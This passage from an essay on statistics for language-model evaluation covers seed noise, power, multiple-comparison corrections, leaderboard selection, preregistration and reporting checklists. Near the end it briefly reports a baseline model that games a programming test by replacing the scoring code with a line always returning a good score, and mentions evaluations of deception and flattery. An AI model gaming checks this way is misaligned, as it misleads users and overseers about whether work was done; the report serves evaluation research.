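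The two kinds of noise also don't rise and fall together. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed, and found statistically significant differences more often than chance would produce on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and less often on HellaSwag. On Natural Questions, someone relying on a paired test alone could therefore mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

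### How much training runs vary

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used supervised fine-tuning to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They had compared datasets and training recipes using single runs for several weeks before they trained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any data or recipe effect they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

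They estimate the sampling error from their benchmark's particular questions at 3.4 points either way and describe the variation from training as roughly twice as large. Their standard deviation of 4.4 points across training runs is very uncertain, because with three runs its 95 percent interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Answer format also contributed to the differences between runs. In the low-scoring run, 41 percent of the answers lacked the final line the prompt asked for, compared with 10 and 3 percent in the other two, so better grading might have removed some of the apparent seed noise.

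Few studies measure how much preference tuning results vary between training runs. The most direct measurement is in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which repeats ordinary DPO and a new variant with three seeds each and finds standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points on two benchmarks. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, has only two runs per method. Two SimPO runs both scored 57.2 percent, while two KTO runs scored 47.8 and 50.3. The KTO runs were 6.5 points apart on the questions involving four events, so scores on one skill can vary more between runs than the overall score does.

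Other studies provide less direct evidence about transfer claims. With five seeds, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) found that DPO raised a score by 0.089 with a standard deviation of only 0.010, but the score measured how well a model explains internal activity, which the training targeted. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed, but it measured political preferences. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) uses single runs for its main SFT and DPO results and three seeds to check that the trends hold. None of these studies measures how much scores on untargeted skills vary under RLHF with a learned reward model.

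Reinforcement learning with checkable answers is better documented, and standard deviations of half a point to one point are common. In *QLPO* (2026), which aims to shorten a model's reasoning, the standard deviations were 0.4 to 0.7 points for accuracy averaged over five tests. The new method's lead in accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.4 points, so *QLPO* is right to treat accuracy as unchanged and claim only shorter answers. The starting checkpoint may also affect the standard deviation. *PRIOR* (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to two versions of a model and found standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points, but with only three runs each, the difference could be chance.

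Some training is much less stable. *What Broke & Why* reports a standard deviation of about 5 points for its reinforcement learning runs. The results also may not follow a bell curve. In one of the random-reward experiments by Mao and colleagues, a single run that went from 13.5 to 80.0 percent accounted for over 90 percent of the total gain from 16 runs. The other 15 improved by less than half a point on average. A standard deviation describes such results badly, and a team with three seeds would probably have missed the large gain.

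The GSM8K example gives very different answers across this range. The last two columns show how many runs per method a team would need to detect a true difference of 2 points or 1 point:

| Standard deviation between runs | Standard error of the 2.3-point gap | $z$ | Runs to detect 2 points | Runs to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, as in the DPO runs | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.0, as assumed above | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4 | 16 |
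| 4.4, as in the Greek study | 6.3 | 0.4 | 76 | 304 |

### How many seeds a claim needs

The numbers of runs in the table come from a standard formula. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ runs has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$. To detect a true difference of $\delta$, a team needs about

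$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs in each arm, meaning that many tuned models and that many controls. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs. At its standard deviation of 5 points, *What Broke & Why* calculates 16 runs for a five-point gain and almost 100 for a two-point gain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted a 90 percent chance of detection and would have needed about 11 runs for their largest effect and 40 for one half that size.

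When the formula gives a small number of runs, the team needs somewhat more, because it also has to estimate $\sigma$ from those few runs. With a standard deviation of 1 point, a $t$-test needs about 6 runs per arm, rather than 4, to detect a two-point difference, and about 17 to detect a one-point difference. When $\sigma$ is small, the formula can give a single run, but the team can't estimate $\sigma$ from one run.

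*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared its method with a baseline on three seeds and found gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, an average of 3.15. Multiplying the standard error by the usual 1.96 would give a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 3.8 points. With only three pairs of runs, the correct multiplier is 4.3, which widens the interval to 1.64 to 4.65. The gain is still clearly positive, but a gain of one point with the same spread would not have been. Using the same seed for both methods didn't reduce the noise here, since the three differences had a standard deviation of 0.61, slightly more than one would expect from unrelated runs.

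The formula covers only the noise between runs, and extra seeds can't make up for a small test. Suppose the team in the GSM8K example trained 16 models per arm and the average difference stayed at 2.3 points. Seed noise would almost disappear, but if the paired error of 1.1 points came entirely from the questions, $z$ would still be only 2.0. In practice, some of that error is sampling noise, which averaging over 16 models would also reduce. Reducing the rest would take more questions.

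### When a run is too expensive to repeat

Researchers often say that large training runs are too expensive to repeat. *dFlowGRPO* (2026), which trains image-generating models, cites the compute required as its reason for doing only one training run, and repeats the evaluation with three seeds instead. This is useful, but it measures only sampling noise. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports similar figures and correctly notes that repeated tests of one checkpoint don't estimate the variance between training runs.

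Repeating training with different seeds is more feasible for preference tuning than for pretraining. DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model took 10 hours on 8 GPUs, so four tuned models and four controls would take 640 GPU-hours. The 70-billion-parameter version took 19 hours on 64 GPUs, well under half the compute used for its supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning usually takes more compute, but *MLToolBench* (2026) repeated it with three seeds on a 35-billion-parameter model and found a standard deviation of about 1 point. Only the largest developers train models whose tuning would take too much compute to repeat even two or three times, and those developers also have the most computing power.

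One substitute is to measure seed noise on a smaller model, but nobody knows how to scale the result up. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and at most half a point at 32 billion. In the fine-tuning runs for Tülu 3, the larger model varied more. Five seeds of the 8-billion-parameter model stayed within 0.3 points of each other, while three seeds of the larger one spanned 2.6 points.

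The gain may not carry over to a larger model either. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on 25 different pretraining datasets, checking how often two 150-million-parameter models ranked in the same order as the corresponding 1-billion-parameter models. The order agreed 89 percent of the time on MMLU but only 46 percent on GSM8K, no better than chance. Scoring the probability each model gave to the correct answer, instead of counting right answers, raised the GSM8K figure to 77 percent. But preference tuning changes a model's style, which can lower the probability of the reference solution even if the model's arithmetic is unchanged.

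Another substitute is the spread in scores between neighbouring checkpoints, which requires no extra training. Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, the spread over a run's last checkpoints explained 82 percent of the variation in starting-weight noise and 86 percent of the variation in data-order noise. Neighbouring checkpoints are therefore a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy. But these were pretraining runs and the result is a correlation, so it doesn't establish how large the seed noise would be in a short DPO run.

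Checkpoints from the same run also share the effect of its seed. If the Greek study had saved several checkpoints near the end of its 68.7 percent run, they would probably all have had similarly low scores. *What Broke & Why* therefore rejects using the spread between checkpoints to calculate how many seeds are needed. Averaging the last few checkpoints of both the tuned model and the control is still worthwhile, because it removes some short-term noise from the comparison.

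A team that has already trained many models for other reasons can sometimes pool them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared 15 separately trained models, some with a second phase of training and some without, and found a difference of 6.9 points between the two groups. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, though in any one pair of models it would have been within the seed noise. A team studying preference tuning could do the same with the runs it makes while adjusting its settings, provided that it trains a control for each setting and includes every run.

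## Correcting for the number of comparisons

A statistically significant difference may still be weak evidence if a team found it by looking through many results. Suppose preference tuning has no effect on any of six skills, and a team tests each skill at the usual 5 percent level. Each test then has a 5 percent chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^6\approx0.26$, or about 26 percent.

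The search also inflates the size of the best result. If each difference has a standard error of 1.9 points and every true effect is zero, the average difference is zero, but the largest of six will typically be well above it:

| Comparisons | Chance of at least one false positive | Average size of the best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 points |
| 6 | 26% | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 64% | 3.5 points |
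| 216 | nearly 100% | 5.3 points |

Half of the false positives will be losses. Across six tests, a team that would report only gains has a 14 percent chance of reporting at least one false positive, while a team that would also report losses, as an alignment tax, has a 26 percent chance.

A prediction made in advance avoids this problem. Suppose a team predicts that its harmlessness data will improve GSM8K, then finds a gain of 3.8 points, twice the standard error. Without a real effect, a difference that large in either direction would appear about 5 percent of the time. A second team gets the same GSM8K result but made no prediction and picked GSM8K because it stood out among six tests. Without any real effects, at least one of the six differences would be that large 24 percent of the time, so the result is weaker evidence for the second team's claim.

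### Counting the family

The family of comparisons contains every test from which the reported gain could have been picked, including tests left out of the paper. In *evalci*, a paper describing a software library for comparing models, Chandrahas (2026) calls it a common error to leave out comparisons that a team made but didn't report.

Suppose a team tunes a model with three values of $\beta$, saves four checkpoints from each run, and tests every checkpoint on seven benchmarks in two prompt formats. That makes $3\times4\times7\times2=168$ comparisons with the starting checkpoint, though the paper may report only seven. The team can reduce the number of comparisons it must correct for by making its choices without using the benchmark results. If it sets $\beta$ by how well the model follows the preferences, always keeps the last checkpoint, and picks the format on practice questions, only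 seven comparisons remain, one per benchmark. If it also names one benchmark in advance, the claim about that benchmark involves a single comparison.

The way a team picks the systems for its final comparison can also hide comparisons. *MoE–LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) compares eight systems and reports the seven comparisons with the base model, but it corrects for all 28 possible pairs, so the number of comparisons it corrects for doesn't depend on which systems win. This is stricter than necessary for a team that had planned only those seven comparisons.

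In the SimPO study, Meng and colleagues report nine methods on four starting models and six tests, which makes a family of $9\times4\times6=216$ comparisons. If no method had a real effect, about 11 comparisons would still pass the 5 percent level in one direction or the other. Correlation between the results does not change that expected number, but it tends to make false positives occur in clusters.

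Many of the differences are much too large to be explained by the choice of questions. A difference on GSM8K has a standard error of at most about 1.4 points by Wang's rule of thumb. With 216 comparisons, the strictest common correction requires a difference of 3.7 standard errors, or about 5.1 points. Eighteen of the 36 GSM8K differences are larger than that, 15 of them losses and three gains. Adding seed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point would raise the requirement to about 6.3 points, and 15 of the 18 would still meet it. Correcting for the number of comparisons can't explain why *LSC-DPO* found opposite effects with nearly the same recipe, because it doesn't account for prompt format.

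The published table also leaves out the search for training settings. Meng and colleagues list four learning rates for every method, plus between three and 16 combinations of method-specific settings. Trying every listed combination on all four starting models would take 976 training runs, compared with 36 published models. The paper doesn't report how many runs were done. How much this matters depends on the score used to choose the settings. If it was one of the chat benchmarks on which the paper mainly compares the methods, the search inflates the chat scores directly and the GSM8K scores hardly at all. A team that searched the same grid for the best GSM8K score would have to count every run as a comparison.

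Often nobody remembers how many comparisons were made. A reader can still work out how many a result could allow for and remain significant, by dividing 0.05 by its p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect. A result with a p-value of 0.004 remains significant with up to 12 comparisons, while one with a p-value of 0.03 is significant only if it was the only comparison made.

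Statistics alone can't settle which tests belong in a family, and nobody expects a laboratory to correct for every test it has ever run. It makes most sense to include every test that could have supported the claim. "Preference tuning improves reasoning" could rest on any reasoning test the team tried, so all of them count. The family is smaller for "Preference tuning improves GSM8K", but only if the team chose GSM8K before it saw the scores.

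### Variants that stay private

The clearest evidence of selective reporting comes from public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies could test several private versions of a model on the voting site Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the gap was noise, but a company that published only the second score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, as they disclose. The experiment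 with identical copies is still persuasive, because a difference in quality can't explain the result.

Hidden variants are less of a problem when they make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured how closely the scores of related models move together when the test questions change. Among ten DPO versions of a Qwen model, the typical correlation was 0.81. In their families of models trained by supervised fine-tuning, it was between 0.42 and 0.58. If the correlation between all pairs is $\rho$, the best of several equally good models beats their average by

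$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\times(\text{the excess for independent models}).$$

With a standard error of 1.4 points per score, the best of ten independent models would come out 2.2 points ahead by chance. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this lead falls to 1.5 points, and at a correlation of 0.81 it falls to 0.9. Trying ten DPO settings and keeping the best is therefore less misleading than doing the same with ten unrelated models, but 0.9 points is still as large as some published gains. These figures include only the chance variation from the choice of questions, and differences in training seed add more.

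Yang and Chen then asked how many private variants a developer could have tried before a published lead lost its statistical support. They examined 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model beats the next-ranked model from another developer. Only three had statistical support even without any correction, so hidden selection could change the verdict on only those three. One was the top-ranked model's lead, which would still be supported after 11 private variants if nothing were known about their correlation, and after 13 to 17 under the correlations that Yang and Chen considered, but would not be supported after 27. They don't know how many variants its developers tried, and they don't accuse anyone of hiding results.

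Choosing among prompts can also add unreported comparisons. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching and sorting, with about 40 sensible prompts for each of 11 tasks. When one model got its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it could rise from fifth place to third. When the others got their worst prompts instead, any of the six could come first, though no single competitor could arrange that on a public ranking. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that this "prompt hacking" need not be deliberate, because a developer may just report the prompt that worked best during development.

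### Three corrections on six results

Suppose a team compares its tuned model with a control on six tests and gets these invented p-values. Each of the last three columns shows the limit that a correction sets for that row:

| Test | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| ARC | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| HumanEval | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
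| HellaSwag | 0.041 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| MMLU | 0.20 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| MATH-500 | 0.61 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, the first four results pass.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result, here 0.0083, as the significance threshold for each test. Only GSM8K's p-value is below it. If each of the six tests has a 0.83 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is at most 5 percent, however the tests are related.

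Sture Holm published a less conservative version of the Bonferroni correction in 1979. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/6$, the next with $0.05/5$, then $0.05/4$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. GSM8K passes, but ARC's p-value of 0.012 is above $0.05/5 = 0.01$, so only the GSM8K result remains significant. If ARC's p-value had been 0.009, it would have passed under Holm but not under Bonferroni, which uses $0.05/6 \approx 0.0083$ for every comparison.

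The limits can loosen because only a test with no real effect can produce a false positive. If four of the six effects are zero, Holm can pass at most two real effects before it reaches the first of those four. At that point the limit is at most $0.05/4$, the Bonferroni limit for four tests. Holm therefore gives the same protection as Bonferroni while keeping every result that Bonferroni keeps, and sometimes more. There is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except that a reader can do it in their head.

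Chandrahas applied the Holm correction to the published MMLU scores of nine well-known models, which form 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after the correction, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All three would have been significant at the 5 percent level without it. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. A paired comparison would have less noise and might well show that some of the three gaps are significant.

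In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a procedure that limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results a team declares significant. Bonferroni and Holm instead limit the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, as Holm does, and gives the one in position $i$ of $m$ a limit of $0.05\,i/m$. It then finds the last p-value within its limit and declares that result and all those before it significant. Here the last is ARC, with a p-value of 0.012 against a limit of 0.0167, so the procedure keeps GSM8K and ARC.

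Because the search starts from the bottom of the list, one result can cause another to be kept. If HellaSwag's p-value had been 0.033 instead of 0.041, it would have been within its limit of 0.0333. The procedure would then have kept all of the first four results, including HumanEval, whose p-value is above its own limit.

Holm is the better choice for a single headline claim picked from several tests. If the abstract says that preference tuning improves arithmetic, a low average error rate over a list of findings does not ensure that this one claim is reliable. In this example, the team could use its GSM8K result as the headline claim.

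Benjamini–Hochberg suits a survey of many skills, where readers want a list of likely effects and can tolerate a few mistakes. For example, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 123 models to compare 54 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and applied the procedure within each relevant set of tests. They also repeated their analyses after grouping tokenizers that differed only in minor settings, so that near-copies didn't count as independent evidence. A team running such a survey shouldn't put its weakest surviving result in the abstract, because the 5 percent applies to the list as a whole and the results near the limit are the most likely to be mistakes.

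The choice of correction can decide the outcome. *ProactBench* (2026) tests whether assistants do useful things that the user didn't ask for. It compares its scores with those of existing benchmarks, making 36 comparisons across 16 models. For one score, three of the six correlations with existing benchmarks were significant without correction. The same three remained significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, but none did under Holm. *ProactBench* treats this as a sign that the score measures something different from existing benchmarks. But failing a correction doesn't show that a correlation is zero, and with only 16 models, the study could equally have been too small to detect a moderate relationship.

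### When the tests are related

The 26 percent figure assumes independent tests, but the results in a study of preference tuning usually aren't independent. If nine tuned models share a starting checkpoint and that checkpoint scores low on GSM8K by chance, all nine appear to improve. A lucky training seed may also raise one model's scores on several tests.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Comparing all six pairs without correction produced at least one false positive in 19 percent of simulations. That is less than the 26 percent expected from six independent tests, but almost four times the intended 5 percent. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4.2 percent, slightly lower than necessary, because it allows for the worst possible relationship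 between the tests.

A team that has each model's result on every question can get a lower cutoff than Bonferroni's by resampling, if the models' results are correlated. It draws 1,319 questions at random from GSM8K's 1,319, allowing repeats, and recalculates each model's difference from the starting checkpoint. It subtracts the originally observed difference to leave only noise, divides by the standard error, and records the largest value among the models. After several thousand rounds, it uses the value that only 5 percent of rounds exceeded as the cutoff for all the models. This works only if the team includes every model it tried.

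Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. Under a second reasonable method of analysis, only two remained significant. The third had a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033, which is too small a difference to base a claim on.

A simple way to avoid most of this is to test a single average, chosen in advance. Suppose tuning really improves six skills by 2 points each, and each difference has an independent standard error of 1.9. A single test would typically give a $z$ of about 1.1, which is far from significant. The average of the six has a standard error of only $1.9/\sqrt6\approx0.8$, so its $z$ is about 2.6, with no correction needed. The team has to choose the tests and their weights before seeing any results, and leave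 out tests that the preference data target or contain. An average can hide a loss, as it did when DPO lowered a Llama model's arithmetic while its overall score rose. It supports a claim about the set of skills as a whole, so a claim about arithmetic still needs its own test.

Hierarchical models offer another approach. They treat the true effects on different skills as varying around a common average, and pull each measured gain towards that average according to how noisy it is:

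$$\text{estimate}=\bar d+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}^2}\,(d-\bar d).$$

Here $d$ is the measured gain on one test, $\bar d$ is the average gain over all the tests, and $\tau$ is how much the true effects vary from skill to skill. Suppose the average gain is 0.5 points, the best is 4 points, and the standard error is 1.9. If the true effects typically vary by 1 point, the adjustment reduces the best gain to 1.3 points. If they vary by 3 points, the best gain falls only to 3.0. This corrects the exaggerated size of the best result, which Bonferroni and Holm do not. However, a team has to estimate $\tau$, and six tests allow only a very rough estimate. Also, not every statistical model with this name makes this adjustment. The one that Mandujano Reyes recommends treats questions and subjects as varying around an average but not the models being compared, so it needs a separate correction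 for the number of models.

### A confirmation set

The most convincing remedy for searching through many comparisons is new data. A team can use one set of questions to find its best result and a second set to check it. If the team makes its final choice before using the second set, it runs only one test of one prediction on that set, so no correction is necessary.

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured how much of the gain from selecting the best checkpoint remains on questions not used to select it. They used 75 training runs, each with 10 to 31 saved checkpoints. They split the test questions in half, used one half to find the most accurate checkpoint in each run, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. The selected checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it, but only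 0.05 points better on the other half, which is indistinguishable from zero. Almost the entire gain came from choosing and scoring on the same questions. These runs used supervised fine-tuning, so the exact figures may not apply to DPO, but the mechanism is not specific to one kind of training.

Splitting a test makes its scores less precise. With half of GSM8K's questions, a standard error of 1.4 points becomes 2.0. The result also depends somewhat on which questions land in each part. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reduce this dependence for teams that search over prompts. The team first freezes a shortlist of candidates, then splits a set of questions not used in the search many times. For each split, it uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and it averages the results across splits. In the paper's experiments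 on MMLU-Pro, reporting the winner's own score sometimes overstated performance enough to change the verdict on whether a tuned prompt beat the default.

To test a transfer claim, the team needs to repeat both the tuning and the control with new seeds, then score all the new models on new questions. Scoring only the original models on new questions isn't enough, because the best of ten tuned models may have done well thanks to a lucky training seed.

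### Preregistration

A confirmation set helps only if the team had settled on its prediction before using it, and preregistration provides a record of that. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes preregistration as specifying what you will do and what you expect to find before you carry out the study. The practice is increasingly common in medicine and psychology, but in 2021 it was rarely discussed in research on language processing. Workshops at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tried it as a publication model in 2020 and 2021 (both cited in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, 2023).

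To preregister a transfer claim, a team needs only to name the main test, the control, the expected direction and the analysis, say which other tests are secondary, and post this plan with a public time stamp. As *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) explains, researchers then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures from it. The team can still run 50 other tests, but readers will know which test it chose in advance as the main one.

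Proposals differ on whether anyone should review the plan. Van Miltenburg and colleagues argue for registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study before the results exist. A journal that has accepted the plan also can't reject the paper because the gain failed to appear. But months of review are a serious drawback when models go out of date so quickly, and a time-stamped plan that nobody reviews still gives most of the protection against changing the outcome measures after seeing the results.

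A time stamp doesn't prove that a team hadn't already seen the results. *A Two-Sided Discussion* compares language research to epidemiology rather than to clinical trials. Epidemiologists mostly analyse existing data, and in language research anyone can download a public model, test it on GSM8K, and "predict" the result a week later. Studies of preference tuning can avoid this problem more easily than much of the field, because a new training run produces results that nobody could have seen. After their first analysis, for example, Chang and colleagues fixed the protocol for 12 further runs before training them, and chose the checkpoints before opening the test set.

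### Does correction do more harm than good?

Corrections do hide real effects, which is a common objection to them. Suppose tuning raises a score by 4 points and the standard error is 1.9. A single test detects the gain 56 percent of the time. With Bonferroni, this falls to 30 percent for a family of six tests and 6 percent for a family of 216. A researcher who corrects for everything and then claims that preference tuning has no side effects has made a worse mistake than the false positive that the correction prevents.

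The number of questions needed to keep the same chance of detection rises slowly with the number of comparisons. If all the noise comes from the questions, an 80 percent chance takes about 1.5 times as many questions for six comparisons as for one, and 2.6 times as many for 216. Naming one main test in advance requires no extra questions. Skipping the correction doesn't make a noisy study informative. If the true gain is 1 point and the standard error is 1.9, only measured gains above 3.7 points pass the ordinary test, so every gain that passes is at least 3.7 times the true gain. Corrections make this exaggeration worse because only the largest estimates pass them. A significant result from a search therefore needs a fresh measurement of its size, even if it remains significant after Holm's correction.

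A deeper version of the objection is that the true effect is never exactly zero. Preference tuning changes the weights behind every answer, so it presumably changes every skill a little, and a false positive in the strict sense is impossible. This is a fair criticism of significance tests, but reporting a selected gain of 4 points is still misleading if the true gain is a tenth of a point. Anyone who accepts the argument should report estimates from a hierarchical model, with their uncertainty, rather than uncorrected p-values.

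Teams need to be free to explore, because many side effects of training were surprises that a team would have missed if it had looked only at what it predicted. Others worry that these rules would stifle exploration, but a team that labels its results as exploratory and publishes all of them doesn't need to correct them. The problem is presenting a surprise as if it had been the hypothesis all along. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) uses psychologists' term for this, HARKing, which stands for hypothesizing after the results are known. In machine learning, it may mean trying many ideas on a benchmark and publishing only the most promising, or choosing the measure or the dataset after seeing the results. A team that tests 20 skills and finds a surprising gain on one of them has a good reason to run another experiment that tests the gain as a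 prediction.

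## What a credible report contains, tried on a 2026 claim

Most of the checks described so far need information that only the research team has, such as how many models it trained and what its preference data contained, so readers can judge a gain only if the team publishes this information. The stronger the team's claim, the more it should publish. Reporting a higher GSM8K score requires the least evidence, crediting preference tuning with the gain requires more, and claiming that the model learned a new skill requires the most.

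### Three levels of claim

To mention a gain at all, a team should report four things:

| What to report | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The starting checkpoint's score on the same test | Gains from supervised fine-tuning or other earlier training |
| Prompt format, sampling settings and share of readable answers, for both models | Better formatting that looks like skill |
| An error margin based on question-by-question results | A lucky set of questions or answers |
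| Every test the team ran, and how many models and checkpoints it tried | A lucky result picked from many, and losses elsewhere |

None of this takes any extra training. To claim transfer, the team should add:

| What to report | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Subjects of the tuning prompts, instructions to labellers, training data of any reward model, and tests used to choose settings | Direct training on the skill |
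| A search of the tuning data for test questions | Answers memorized during tuning |
| A control run with the same data but uninformative labels | Gains from further training or from the text of the answers |
| Several seeds for both the tuned model and the control | A lucky training run |
| A main test named in advance, or a correction for multiple comparisons | A chance result presented as a finding |
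| A repeat on an unrelated model family | A quirk of one developer's pretraining |
| Human checks of any language model used as a grader | A grader that rewards tone or length |

To claim a new skill, rather than more frequent use of an old one, it also needs:

| What to report | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The starting checkpoint's score with its best prompt, including worked examples | An ability that a better prompt would have brought out |
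| Success rates over many attempts for the starting checkpoint, the control and the tuned model | A rare success that has become more common |
| Scores on questions newer than all the training data | Answers recalled from pretraining |
| Scores on altered problems that need the same skill | A memorized template |

A report that omits an item can still be useful, but it supports a more limited claim. If a laboratory keeps its preference data secret, outsiders can't tell whether the data targeted the skill, but the laboratory can still report that the score rose.

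Supporting a transfer claim takes the most compute. Adding a second model family would double the earlier estimate of 640 GPU-hours for four tuned models and four controls. A large laboratory could easily afford this, but a university group might not be able to. Such a group can publish the gain with the evidence in the first table and leave others to investigate its cause.

### What official guidance covers

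In 2026, government bodies published several guides to testing language models. They cover most of what a team needs to report a gain. But they are about testing finished models, so they help little with control runs or training seeds.

In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2, a draft about automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary, and divides them into choosing a test, running it and reporting the results.

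Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses these practices. The NIST draft asks evaluators to account for noise from both the questions and the model's answers, consider publishing results for each question, and qualify their claims. It also warns that an error margin may leave out variation from the prompt format. The Princeton researchers want more emphasis on repeated tests, which in their view the draft treats mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. In their study of 14 models, they ran each task five times. They argue that two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. Preference tuning could change how consistently a model fails on the same tasks without changing its average score.

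A second NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all questions of that kind. Generalized accuracy has a wider error margin because the test contains only a sample of those questions. NIST compared 22 models on tests including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and notes that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that tuning improved a model's ability in science is about generalized accuracy, so it needs to use the wider margin.

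The most practical advice comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they test it, compare automatic graders with human judgements on a representative sample, and keep full logs. It also advises them to choose prompts using different questions from those that produce the final result, and calls failing to do this one of the most common and serious mistakes.

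The network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70 to 80 percent of a test's questions to choose prompts and settings and the rest for the final score, though it says the absolute number of questions matters more. The remaining 20 to 30 percent is too few for most transfer claims. A quarter of GSM8K is about 330 questions, which would double the standard error of a 60 percent score from 1.3 to 2.7 points. GSM8K has a separate training set, so a team can choose its prompts there and keep all 1,319 test questions for the final score.

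The network doesn't cover the interpretation of results, including what caused a gain. It also excludes what it calls propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way rather than what it can do. Much of the evidence for the largest transfer claim of 2026 comes from such evaluations.

### What OpenAI trained and measured

The claim comes from a study by Jagadeesh and colleagues, who rewarded an OpenAI model for 15 "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They report that it then did better than a baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations outside the training data, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. When they limited this training to conversations about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. The reward depends on written criteria for each conversation rather than comparisons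 between answers, so this isn't preference tuning in the strict sense, but the claim has the same form and needs the same evidence.

A language model wrote each training conversation from a description of one trait and one of 12 domains. In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a visit in 50 minutes, which would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. The criteria reward a cautious plan, such as updating only a few robots that are on their chargers, and a plain statement of the remaining risk.

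Most of the 53 evaluations measure conduct rather than capability, such as whether a model deceives people, cheats on programming tasks, flatters users or helps with harmful requests. In one example, a user wants to improve a program that detects abusive comments, and the tests require only a high score. The baseline's response is to replace the scoring code with a line that always returns a good score, while the trait-trained model's response explains how to improve the program. The second response is better conduct, but it doesn't show that the model has become a better programmer. The health evaluations partly measure knowledge, and some of the largest gains there were in factual accuracy.

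The study meets some parts of the standard and not others:

| Item | Conduct evaluations | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with the same start and compute | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt formats and sampling settings | Not reported | Not reported |
| Error margins | Yes | Yes |
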